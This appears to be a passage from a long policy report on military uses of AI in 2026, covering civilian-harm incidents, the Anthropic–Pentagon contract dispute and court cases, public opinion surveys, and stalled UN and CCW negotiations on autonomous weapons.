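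Whether a ban would cover the Biari case depends on its wording. Israel already wanted to kill Biari, so the audio tool did not recommend a target. A ban on "target recommendations" might not cover such a tool, but Human Rights Watch's proposed moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions probably would. Regardless of the wording, a strict limit on civilian deaths would have stopped the attack if the planners had estimated the toll honestly.

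A ban on recommendations would not have applied to the Zaporizhzhia case, but the ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from places where civilians are present would have, if Russia had followed it. Nature's wider pause would have covered all six cases, but it would also have prohibited software that compares satellite images and might have saved the school in Minab.

### Strikes that nobody hears about

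These incidents are a poor guide to how often AI helps or harms civilians, because nearly all of them became known through deaths. A missile that hits a school leaves visible damage and bereaved relatives who talk to reporters, but if an officer cancels a strike because software has spotted children, the only evidence is in a classified log.

People cannot tell from news stories about failures, however many there are, whether a system prevents more strikes on families than it causes. Suppose that a system prevents 50 such strikes in a year and causes five. If reporters uncover three of the five and none of the 50, the public will see only the harm. They would see the same thing if the system had prevented none.

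There seems to be no well-documented public case of an army calling off a strike because AI noticed civilians. The closest case is the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. According to the US Navy's investigation, the ship's computer did not identify the plane as civilian, but its data showed the plane climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. The crew took it for a descending fighter. The data became public only because 290 people died. If the crew had read it correctly, the plane would have landed in Dubai, and nobody would cite the flight as a success for military software.

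Secrecy may explain the lack of known rescues, but rescues may also be rare. Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA study with Ilachinski, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm "so they don't get them". Lewis also said that an army cannot know whether its AI tools are making things better or worse unless it assesses the operations that used them. The feature that Palantir added to Maven after Minab will be a test of this. If it works, it will produce a list of disqualified targets, which the Pentagon could publish with the locations removed.

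Many failures also stay hidden from the public. Al-Rawi's death was reported as involving AI because an official had happened to praise the software to a journalist, and Maven's part in the Barisha attack took about seven years to become public. Other families may have lost someone to a false detection and have no way to find out. The known incidents therefore leave out some rescues and some errors, and nobody can say which group is larger.

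Counting every strike in one place, including those that harmed nobody, avoids part of the problem. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures Shabibi used for Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly two thirds of the increase came from more strikes and the rest from more deaths per strike.

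These numbers are evidence against the claim that Maven made American strikes safer, but they don't prove that it made them more dangerous. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules on strikes there. The looser rules alone could have produced both increases.

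## What AI developers, researchers and the public say

Armies publish little about how they use AI, so Nature's editors relied partly on OpenAI and Google employees, who know a great deal about frontier models. Most of the employees they cited had asked for much less than a pause on AI in war.

### What the employees signed

The best-known statement is "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter published by Google and OpenAI employees in late February 2026. It urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder reported about 225 signatures early on. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gives 573 from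 Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February, and Hehir puts the total at 1,035 by 3 April. Google alone employs well over 100,000 people, so the signatories are a small minority, though others may have agreed but feared for their jobs.

The open letter signed by Google and OpenAI employees makes one demand about domestic surveillance, which is not a use of AI in war, and another about killing by autonomous weapons. Neither demand covers software that recommends targets to an officer, the use that prompted Nature's editorial. The letter was also meant to stop the Pentagon from playing the companies off against each other, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes its complaint that officials were trying to divide them "with fear that the other will give in". The letter is good evidence of what these employees would refuse to support, but it is not a technical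 assessment of how often the models fail.

Around that time, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on its Gemini model. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

In April, after the editorial, more than 560 Google employees made a broader demand, asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They argued that autonomous weapons and mass surveillance could otherwise go ahead without employees' knowledge. Refusing would have kept Gemini out of both targeting and harmless classified work, but it would not have restrained any army that used another company's model.

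### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over the same two uses. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let military customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public account of what followed.

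In autumn 2025, while discussing a new platform for military staff with Anthropic, the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

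Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to the military and essential to it.

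Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected, according to Fortune. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was bad for society when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. The US attack on Iran began on 28 February, while Claude was still part of Maven.

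Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. No American company had received that label before, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

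In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the sanctions on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The Pentagon had argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

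In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it heard the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the court was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding of "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a national-security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

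Anthropic has won against the wider sanctions but remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using the company's products, including in Maven. It had already contracted Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to supply models for its new platform. Anthropic's refusal changed which company's model the military used, but there is little sign that it reduced the military's use of AI.

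Companies can also drop voluntary limits without government pressure of this kind. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI all banned military use of their models and later removed the bans.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes a more measured version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems and then keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Its reason is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

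This argument is serious even for people who like Anthropic's two limits, because another company could set different ones. It might forbid the use of its model to defend an ally that its owner dislikes, and commanders might learn of this only when they needed the model. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. If he described the offer correctly, it is understandable that officers disliked it.

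Anthropic denied that it wanted any such power. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. Michael alleged that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use during an operation, but Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

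Manufacturers often say what their products cannot safely do. A company that sells the army a truck with a ten-tonne limit does not take control of army logistics by setting that limit. The comparison fits Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, which was mainly that Claude was unreliable. It fits surveillance less well, because the company also objected to what the government might do with a product that worked.

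Both Lin and the institute accept that the Pentagon may buy from someone else, which could have ended much of the dispute. Anthropic went to court over the punishment that came with losing the contract. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the appeals court's ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If that is right, companies may become less willing to admit what their models can't do, and the public would lose one of its few sources of information about those models.

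The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause relies on law that is unsettled for autonomous weapons. Jones (2026), in *What does "any lawful use" of AI in war mean?*, notes that many people consider fully autonomous lethal weapons illegal already, while others dispute this. Under the clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers would in practice decide which reading applied, a problem that a contract can avoid by naming the forbidden use.

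If states agreed specific rules, the "any lawful use" clause would change in meaning. For example, if the United States accepted a treaty that required an officer to spend a minimum time reviewing each target, the clause would exclude any quicker review, whichever company supplied the model. This is one argument for the editorial's preference for law over company policy. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) describes a similar division of power in AI generally, in which companies decide what to build and with what safeguards, while states keep strong powers over the companies.

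### What Anthropic did not ask for

Nature's editors mentioned the dispute, but Anthropic did not back their proposal. The company wanted to keep supplying the military, and neither of its limits ruled out using Claude to recommend targets for people to approve.

In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike on the school in Minab. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have crossed the company's red lines. The kind of pause Nature called for would have forbidden such use.

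For this reason, some critics consider the red lines too weak. Opinio Juris calls them "a remarkably low bar" and argues that focusing on fully autonomous weapons draws attention away from the decision-support systems that the same companies are helping to build. In a piece for the AI Now Institute, a research group, Heidy Khlaaf calls the distinction between the two kinds of system superficial in practice. Her criticism is fair where officers approve targets in seconds, but less so where they have the time and authority to reject the software's suggestions.

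Amnesty International USA sets a stricter test, saying that companies must refuse military contracts if they cannot meaningfully prevent or reduce the risk of contributing to grave violations of international law. Anthropic would struggle to meet this test, even with both its limits in place. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them by technical means or see the military's prompts, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the agreement.

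The same lack of information limits what any developer can say about AI in war. Anthropic's staff can study how Claude behaves in their own tests, and their doubts about its reliability fit the results of experiments on language models. But the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version themselves before the military uses it, and Anthropic only answers questions and requests. Its staff don't know how often Claude gives bad advice in real operations, or how often officers catch it. Pentagon officials are better placed to find out.

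Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations, and a company that markets itself as focused on safety does gain something from a public stand. But Anthropic also risked a great deal of business by refusing. The OpenAI and Google employees are harder to accuse of self-interest, since they were opposing terms that their own employers were reportedly negotiating. All this makes the warning about frontier models credible, at least for weapons that act without a person, but it can't establish whether the software now in use has saved civilian lives or led to civilian deaths.

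### Researchers who want a part in arms control

Some AI researchers think their field should help write and enforce the rules on military AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue for this in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a position paper for a leading machine-learning conference.

Fujimoto and Benz begin their argument with nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited while they were still enemies, partly because each could check what the other was doing. They give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads.

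Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Two drones can look the same and carry the same chips even if only one waits for an operator's approval. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Diplomats can't solve that problem alone, which is the best reason for involving people who know how the systems work.

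The paper draws on earlier work by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison to list other ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, it doesn't require large, visible warhead factories, and it may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures as another tool, such as sharing information about military research, which reduce the risk of conflict without limiting weapons.

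Nature's editors wanted armies to stop using AI until states agree on rules, while Fujimoto and Benz think that some of the science needed for good rules does not exist. If they are right, a pause until states can verify compliance might last many years. But states do not need to understand the inside of a neural network to agree on how long officers must review a target, so the missing science is not a reason to delay every rule.

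In a 2024 position paper that Fujimoto and Benz build on, Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues made more specific recommendations. They called for a ban on using autonomous weapons independently of people, agreed definitions of different levels of autonomy, and more openness about what the weapons can do. The proposed ban is close to what the OpenAI and Google employees wanted.

### What people in nine countries think

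The public makes a similar distinction. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Ipsos ran the survey online in January 2026, the month before the war in Iran began. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

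| | AI supplies information | AI suggests what to do | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not lethal** | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests options for attack during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

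In every country, people were more comfortable with non-lethal uses than lethal ones, and least comfortable with the system that destroys enemy units by itself. This gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was larger in Europe than in China and Taiwan, where overall support was higher. Of the lethal uses, people found identifying targets for air strikes the most acceptable.

Average support was above the middle of the scale for everything except the autonomous lethal system in the United Kingdom, which scored 3.89. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place, so British respondents were very slightly opposed on average. The question described a defence system attacking enemy units on a battlefield. Support for a drone that hunts for targets in a city would probably have been lower.

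These results lend little support to Nature's editors. In all nine countries, the average answer favoured using AI to choose targets for air strikes, the use that worried the editors most. The public is much more sympathetic to the employees' red line on autonomous killing.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of support for military AI was how much people think AI benefits society in general, for example by helping the economy grow. Each extra point on that seven-point measure went with 0.45 points more support, after allowing for the other factors. Hawkish views about military force were the second strongest predictor, with 0.17 points more support per point.

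Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. It did predict opposition to the autonomous lethal system, but much less strongly than views of AI's benefits predicted support for it. People seem to object to that use without objecting to military AI as a whole. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, so nationality is a weak predictor of a person's view.

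Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some respondents may fear AI because it is powerful and so want their own army to have it. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to whatever a survey asks. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations or show that liking AI causes people to accept it in war.

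Other research suggests that some of this opinion could change with the evidence. Jungherr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, which found that some opponents of autonomous weapons object on principle, while others object because of what they expect the weapons to do. The second group might change their minds if AI were shown to reduce civilian deaths, or become more opposed if it were shown to increase them.

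The nine-country survey asked about air strikes without telling respondents how often the software is wrong, how long an officer spends checking it or how many civilians might die. Most of the countries surveyed were also unlikely to be bombed. The sample did not include Ukraine, Israel or Iran, and people living under air strikes might judge the same software very differently from people whose army carries them out.

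## How close states are to agreeing rules

A pause "until laws can be agreed" would last until negotiations end, and in November 2026 states failed to agree even to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. They gave themselves until 2028 to write a document that might not be binding. It will probably not cover software that recommends targets to officers, which is discussed in other forums that cannot make binding law.

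### The expert group in Geneva

The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine. States add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it.

A group of governmental experts has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017. In 2023 states told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Dutch mission in Geneva, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding statement of intent, so governments that oppose a treaty could help write the elements without committing to one.

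The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept updating it as states commented, which is why diplomats called it the rolling text. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, describes how the group spent some of that time.

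States disagreed over whether to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it. Most wanted to delete it, partly because the rules might otherwise not cover a weapon that injures people or destroys property without killing anyone. States also disagreed over whether a weapon must "identify" targets, as well as select and attack them, to count as autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore wanted this requirement because they feared that a looser description would cover guided missiles. Britain and New Zealand thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could exclude too many weapons. Bruun and colleagues trace both disputes to states' interests in which weapons a future agreement would leave unrestricted.

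The group decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. This gives powerful states a reason to keep taking part, since nobody can outvote them, and an agreement is worth more if it includes them. But it also lets a single government block a text that the other 127 support.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

On 4 September, the last day of the group's mandate, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that diplomats doubted any text would pass because of opposition from the United States and Russia. The group adopted a text that day. A week later, In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

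日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives the most detailed summary of the text. According to this summary, states should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation as appropriate, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. Responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to the machine.

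These are sensible measures, and it matters that the United States, Russia, China and Israel did not block them. But most of them leave each army to make the hard decision about what is appropriate. For example, a commander who sends a drone to search a city for two hours can say that two hours was an appropriate limit.

The ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated the general principles of humanitarian law and had failed to agree on what to prohibit. A ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was dropped from the final text. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

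### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh, from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Supporters of a treaty could point to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026), which found that over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. The number had been 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

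Governments proposed very different plans for the expert group. The table compares three proposals with the decision the conference adopted, using the documents summarised by 日本時事新聞.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Annual meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
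| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Annual meeting in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided status | Annual meeting in 2028 | 10 a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the conference reached its outcome. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his account of the outcome matches the adopted document.

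Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday. A clear majority still backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had put all the operative parts of the plan in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand.

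The majority then made a series of concessions through the night. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument that would presumably be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. Under the draft at about two in the morning, the experts would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been dropped from the draft. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

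The Guardian also attributed the collapse to Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The official document does not name the states that objected. The United States had no need to contest the final wording, because by then the draft no longer committed any state to a treaty.

The change of verb matters less than it seems. If the experts write a full text by 2028 and recommend that states adopt it as a protocol, as the decision expressly allows, they will have negotiated a treaty, whatever term the mandate uses. The new mandate also moves the work forward, since it covers the instrument itself and the old one covered only elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

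The greater problem is that the recommendation also needs consensus, so a government that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can still refuse "binding" in 2028. The experts will also have only 20 days of meetings over the two years, fewer than treaty supporters wanted for 2027 alone.

If all goes well, states could adopt a protocol in late 2028, more than two and a half years after Nature's editorial. It would enter into force six months after 20 states had accepted it, which is unlikely before mid-2029, and would bind only the states that had joined. On the American timetable, the experts would report on a non-binding document to the next review conference in 2031. An army that stopped using AI in March 2026 would therefore have to wait at least three years for a treaty to take effect, if one ever did.

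### Why targeting software falls outside

The experts' text describes an autonomous weapon as one that can kill and can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

That exclusion covers nearly all the targeting described in Gaza and Iran. People decided on the target and the timing when an officer approved a man's name from Lavender after 20 seconds and others chose the hour to bomb his house. The exclusion also covers the targeting of the school in Minab if, as General Petraeus believes, a person made the final decision. The text does describe the Russian drone that searched Zaporizhzhia for fuel canisters, so a protocol based on it would cover that drone but not Maven.

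Some of the agreed measures would also suit decision-support software. An army that has to guard against automation bias in a drone operator has at least as much reason to guard against it in an analyst who approves forty targets in an evening. But under the text, the measures would apply only to autonomous weapons, and each state can decide whether to extend them to other software.

The gap exists because the CCW regulates weapons, and software that gives advice is not clearly a weapon. Widening the expert group's subject would also require consensus. Treaty supporters may not want to try, because they have spent more than ten years on a description of autonomous weapons and a second subject would give their opponents something else to argue about.

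### The forums that do reach it

The UN General Assembly can discuss any military use of AI, and it decides by majority vote. Resolution 79/239 of 24 December 2024 was its first on AI in the military domain as a whole. About 160 states voted for it, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, which led to a UN report in 2025. The Assembly then agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026.

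Those exchanges took place in June, and Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for suspending the use of AI as the basis for targeting decisions. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats the discussions as a new forum for norms on military AI. The forum covers the right subject, but informal exchanges produce no rules. Bruun and colleagues found that many of the international conversations in 2025 were still exploratory, with states trying to agree on terms and list their concerns. The CCW's experts were at a similar stage about ten years ago.

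The UN General Assembly discusses autonomous weapons separately from the wider military use of AI. A draft resolution on autonomous weapons that it considered in 2025 only took note of resolution 79/239, on military AI, and asked that the two discussions complement each other. This separation keeps the autonomous weapons talks focused, but it also means that progress in those talks brings no rules for decision support.

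The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain also cover decision support. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the month before the editorial. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its 20 principles, which cover matters such as human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China did not endorse them. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document at the previous summit in Seoul in 2024. The principles are not binding, and the drop in support is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that such agreements will gradually become law.

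### What the main governments want

The United States relies mainly on its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some of these weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike.

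In a submission to the UN, American officials explained that they define an autonomous weapon by whether people rely on it to select and attack targets. The sophistication of its software makes no difference, which avoids the problem of sorting weapons by their software. But the US directive is about weapons, so it does little to govern a program that draws up a list of targets for an officer.

The American case against a treaty has changed little. The State Department said in 2023 that it was "not the right time" to start negotiating one. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised the worry that a treaty would hamper the countries that obey it, block uses of autonomy that could save lives, and leave out dangerous algorithms outside weapons. Instead, the United States offered a non-binding declaration covering all military uses of AI. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that states can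 put a non-binding document into practice at once and revise it as technology changes, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

The points about speed and scope are both good, given the timetable for a protocol and the fact that the 2023 American declaration covered targeting software, which the proposed treaty does not. But a government can abandon a non-binding promise as quickly as it adopts one. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive without outside approval, and the 2025 cuts to its civilian protection staff show how fast such safeguards can shrink.

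Russia opposes new rules more strongly. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. He also said that autonomous weapons had big advantages under humanitarian law. Russia considers the CCW, where it can veto any decision, the best place for the subject and any other forum counterproductive.

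China welcomed the experts' report and told the same meeting that it supports "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW, but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. It abstained in October when the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations.

Israel voted against that resolution, along with the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea. In the expert group, Israel and India had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states supported. They asked whether it would require control at every stage, from design to use. India did not vote against the resolution in October, but it also had not joined the 42 states that were ready to negotiate in 2025.

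Ukraine was not among the opponents in October either, though it has more reason than most to be cautious about agreeing rules. It is fighting a much larger army, and jamming cuts the link between its pilots and their drones, so a drone that can finish an attack by itself is valuable. But Ukraine is also a victim of such weapons, which have killed people in Zaporizhzhia.

*UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (The Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarising a Guardian report, says that 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called on 22 October for a strict mandate to negotiate. Britain did not join them. Treaty supporters generally favour two tiers of rules, one prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and the other restricting the rest. Austria's delegate argued in September that without common rules, each country would apply its own reading of the law,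 and warned that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing.

The record of the talks supports Austria on the first point. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC say that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States says such control is useful guidance but not a legal requirement. This disagreement makes it hard to defend Russia's view that existing law needs no additions.

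Outside pressure has not changed the opponents' position. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. In August he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their joint appeal for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made a similar call days before the conference (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

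### How large the majority is

The size of the majority for a treaty, which supporters often cite, depends on the question. Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that 130 countries favour a binding treaty and only about a dozen oppose one. The October resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, so it had the support of 92 per cent of the states that took part. A similar resolution in 2025 had the backing of 156 states, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). About 70 states were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, 50 signed the call for a strict mandate, and about a dozen supported the one-year deadline at the conference.

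Support falls as the commitment becomes more specific. A government risks very little by voting for a resolution in New York, because the resolution binds nobody and governments know that rules can still be blocked in the CCW. The majority may still be sincere, and some governments may have backed the later deadline because they thought it had a better chance. But the figure of 163 overstates how many would sign a treaty that restricted their own weapons.

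The majority could leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, through the General Assembly or outside the UN, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold thinks they now have to. Most states still preferred the CCW in 2025, when 96 of them discussed autonomous weapons at the General Assembly's first consultations on them. The failure in November may have changed some minds. A treaty made elsewhere could be stronger and agreed sooner, but the United States, Russia and Israel would be unlikely to join. 日本時事新聞 objects that Japan would have to obey such a treaty while its armed neighbours Russia, North Korea and perhaps China would not.

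### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

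An unwritten agreement between China and the United States can still be useful if both leaders have told their generals about it, but outsiders can't tell what it covers. If "involved" means that a person approves each strike, the agreement would rule out weapons that both countries are developing, so that reading is doubtful. If it means only that a person takes part somewhere in the process, both countries could keep the agreement without changing anything they do.

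### Which agreement would end the pause

A treaty legally binds the states that join it. A political declaration records what governments say they intend to do, and breaking it does some harm to their reputation but violates no law. A national policy binds one country's forces until that country changes it.

| | Legally binding? | Covers decision support? | Do the United States, Russia and China accept it? |
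|---|---|---|---|
| CCW experts' text, September 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 | No | Yes | Russia voted against |
| A Coruña principles | No | Yes | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as policy, for US forces | Hardly | Only the United States |
| A future CCW protocol | For states that join | Probably not | Russia and the United States oppose it |

Nature's editors called for a pause until laws are agreed, even though the American directive was more than ten years old and 35 countries had endorsed the A Coruña declaration a month earlier. They therefore can't have meant that national policies or declarations like these would be enough to end the pause.

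The experts' text of September 2026 is not law and leaves out decision support, but all the main military powers accepted it. Someone who read "agreed" loosely could still say that states had agreed on rules and that the pause was over after six months.

A CCW protocol would be legally binding, so it would meet the editorial's condition for autonomous weapons in the states that joined, perhaps from 2029. For decision support, meeting the condition would require a treaty, but nobody is drafting one or has chosen a forum for it. The CCW's experts took about ten years to agree on a non-binding text about a narrower subject. At that pace, a treaty on targeting software would arrive in the late 2030s or later, so a pause until then would in practice be a ban.

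Under the consensus rule, a government that ignored the pause could block the laws needed to end it, and would have an incentive to do so because its more law-abiding rivals could not use AI in the meantime. An end date would remove that power, as would a condition that each army could meet by itself, such as publishing how its software performs and how long officers spend on each target.

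## Whether a pause could work

Other people besides Nature's editors asked for a halt in 2026, and some of them set conditions that are easier to meet. Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of the editorial. The main objections to a pause come from older arguments about autonomous weapons and from governments explaining why they won't sign agreements.

### Five calls for a halt

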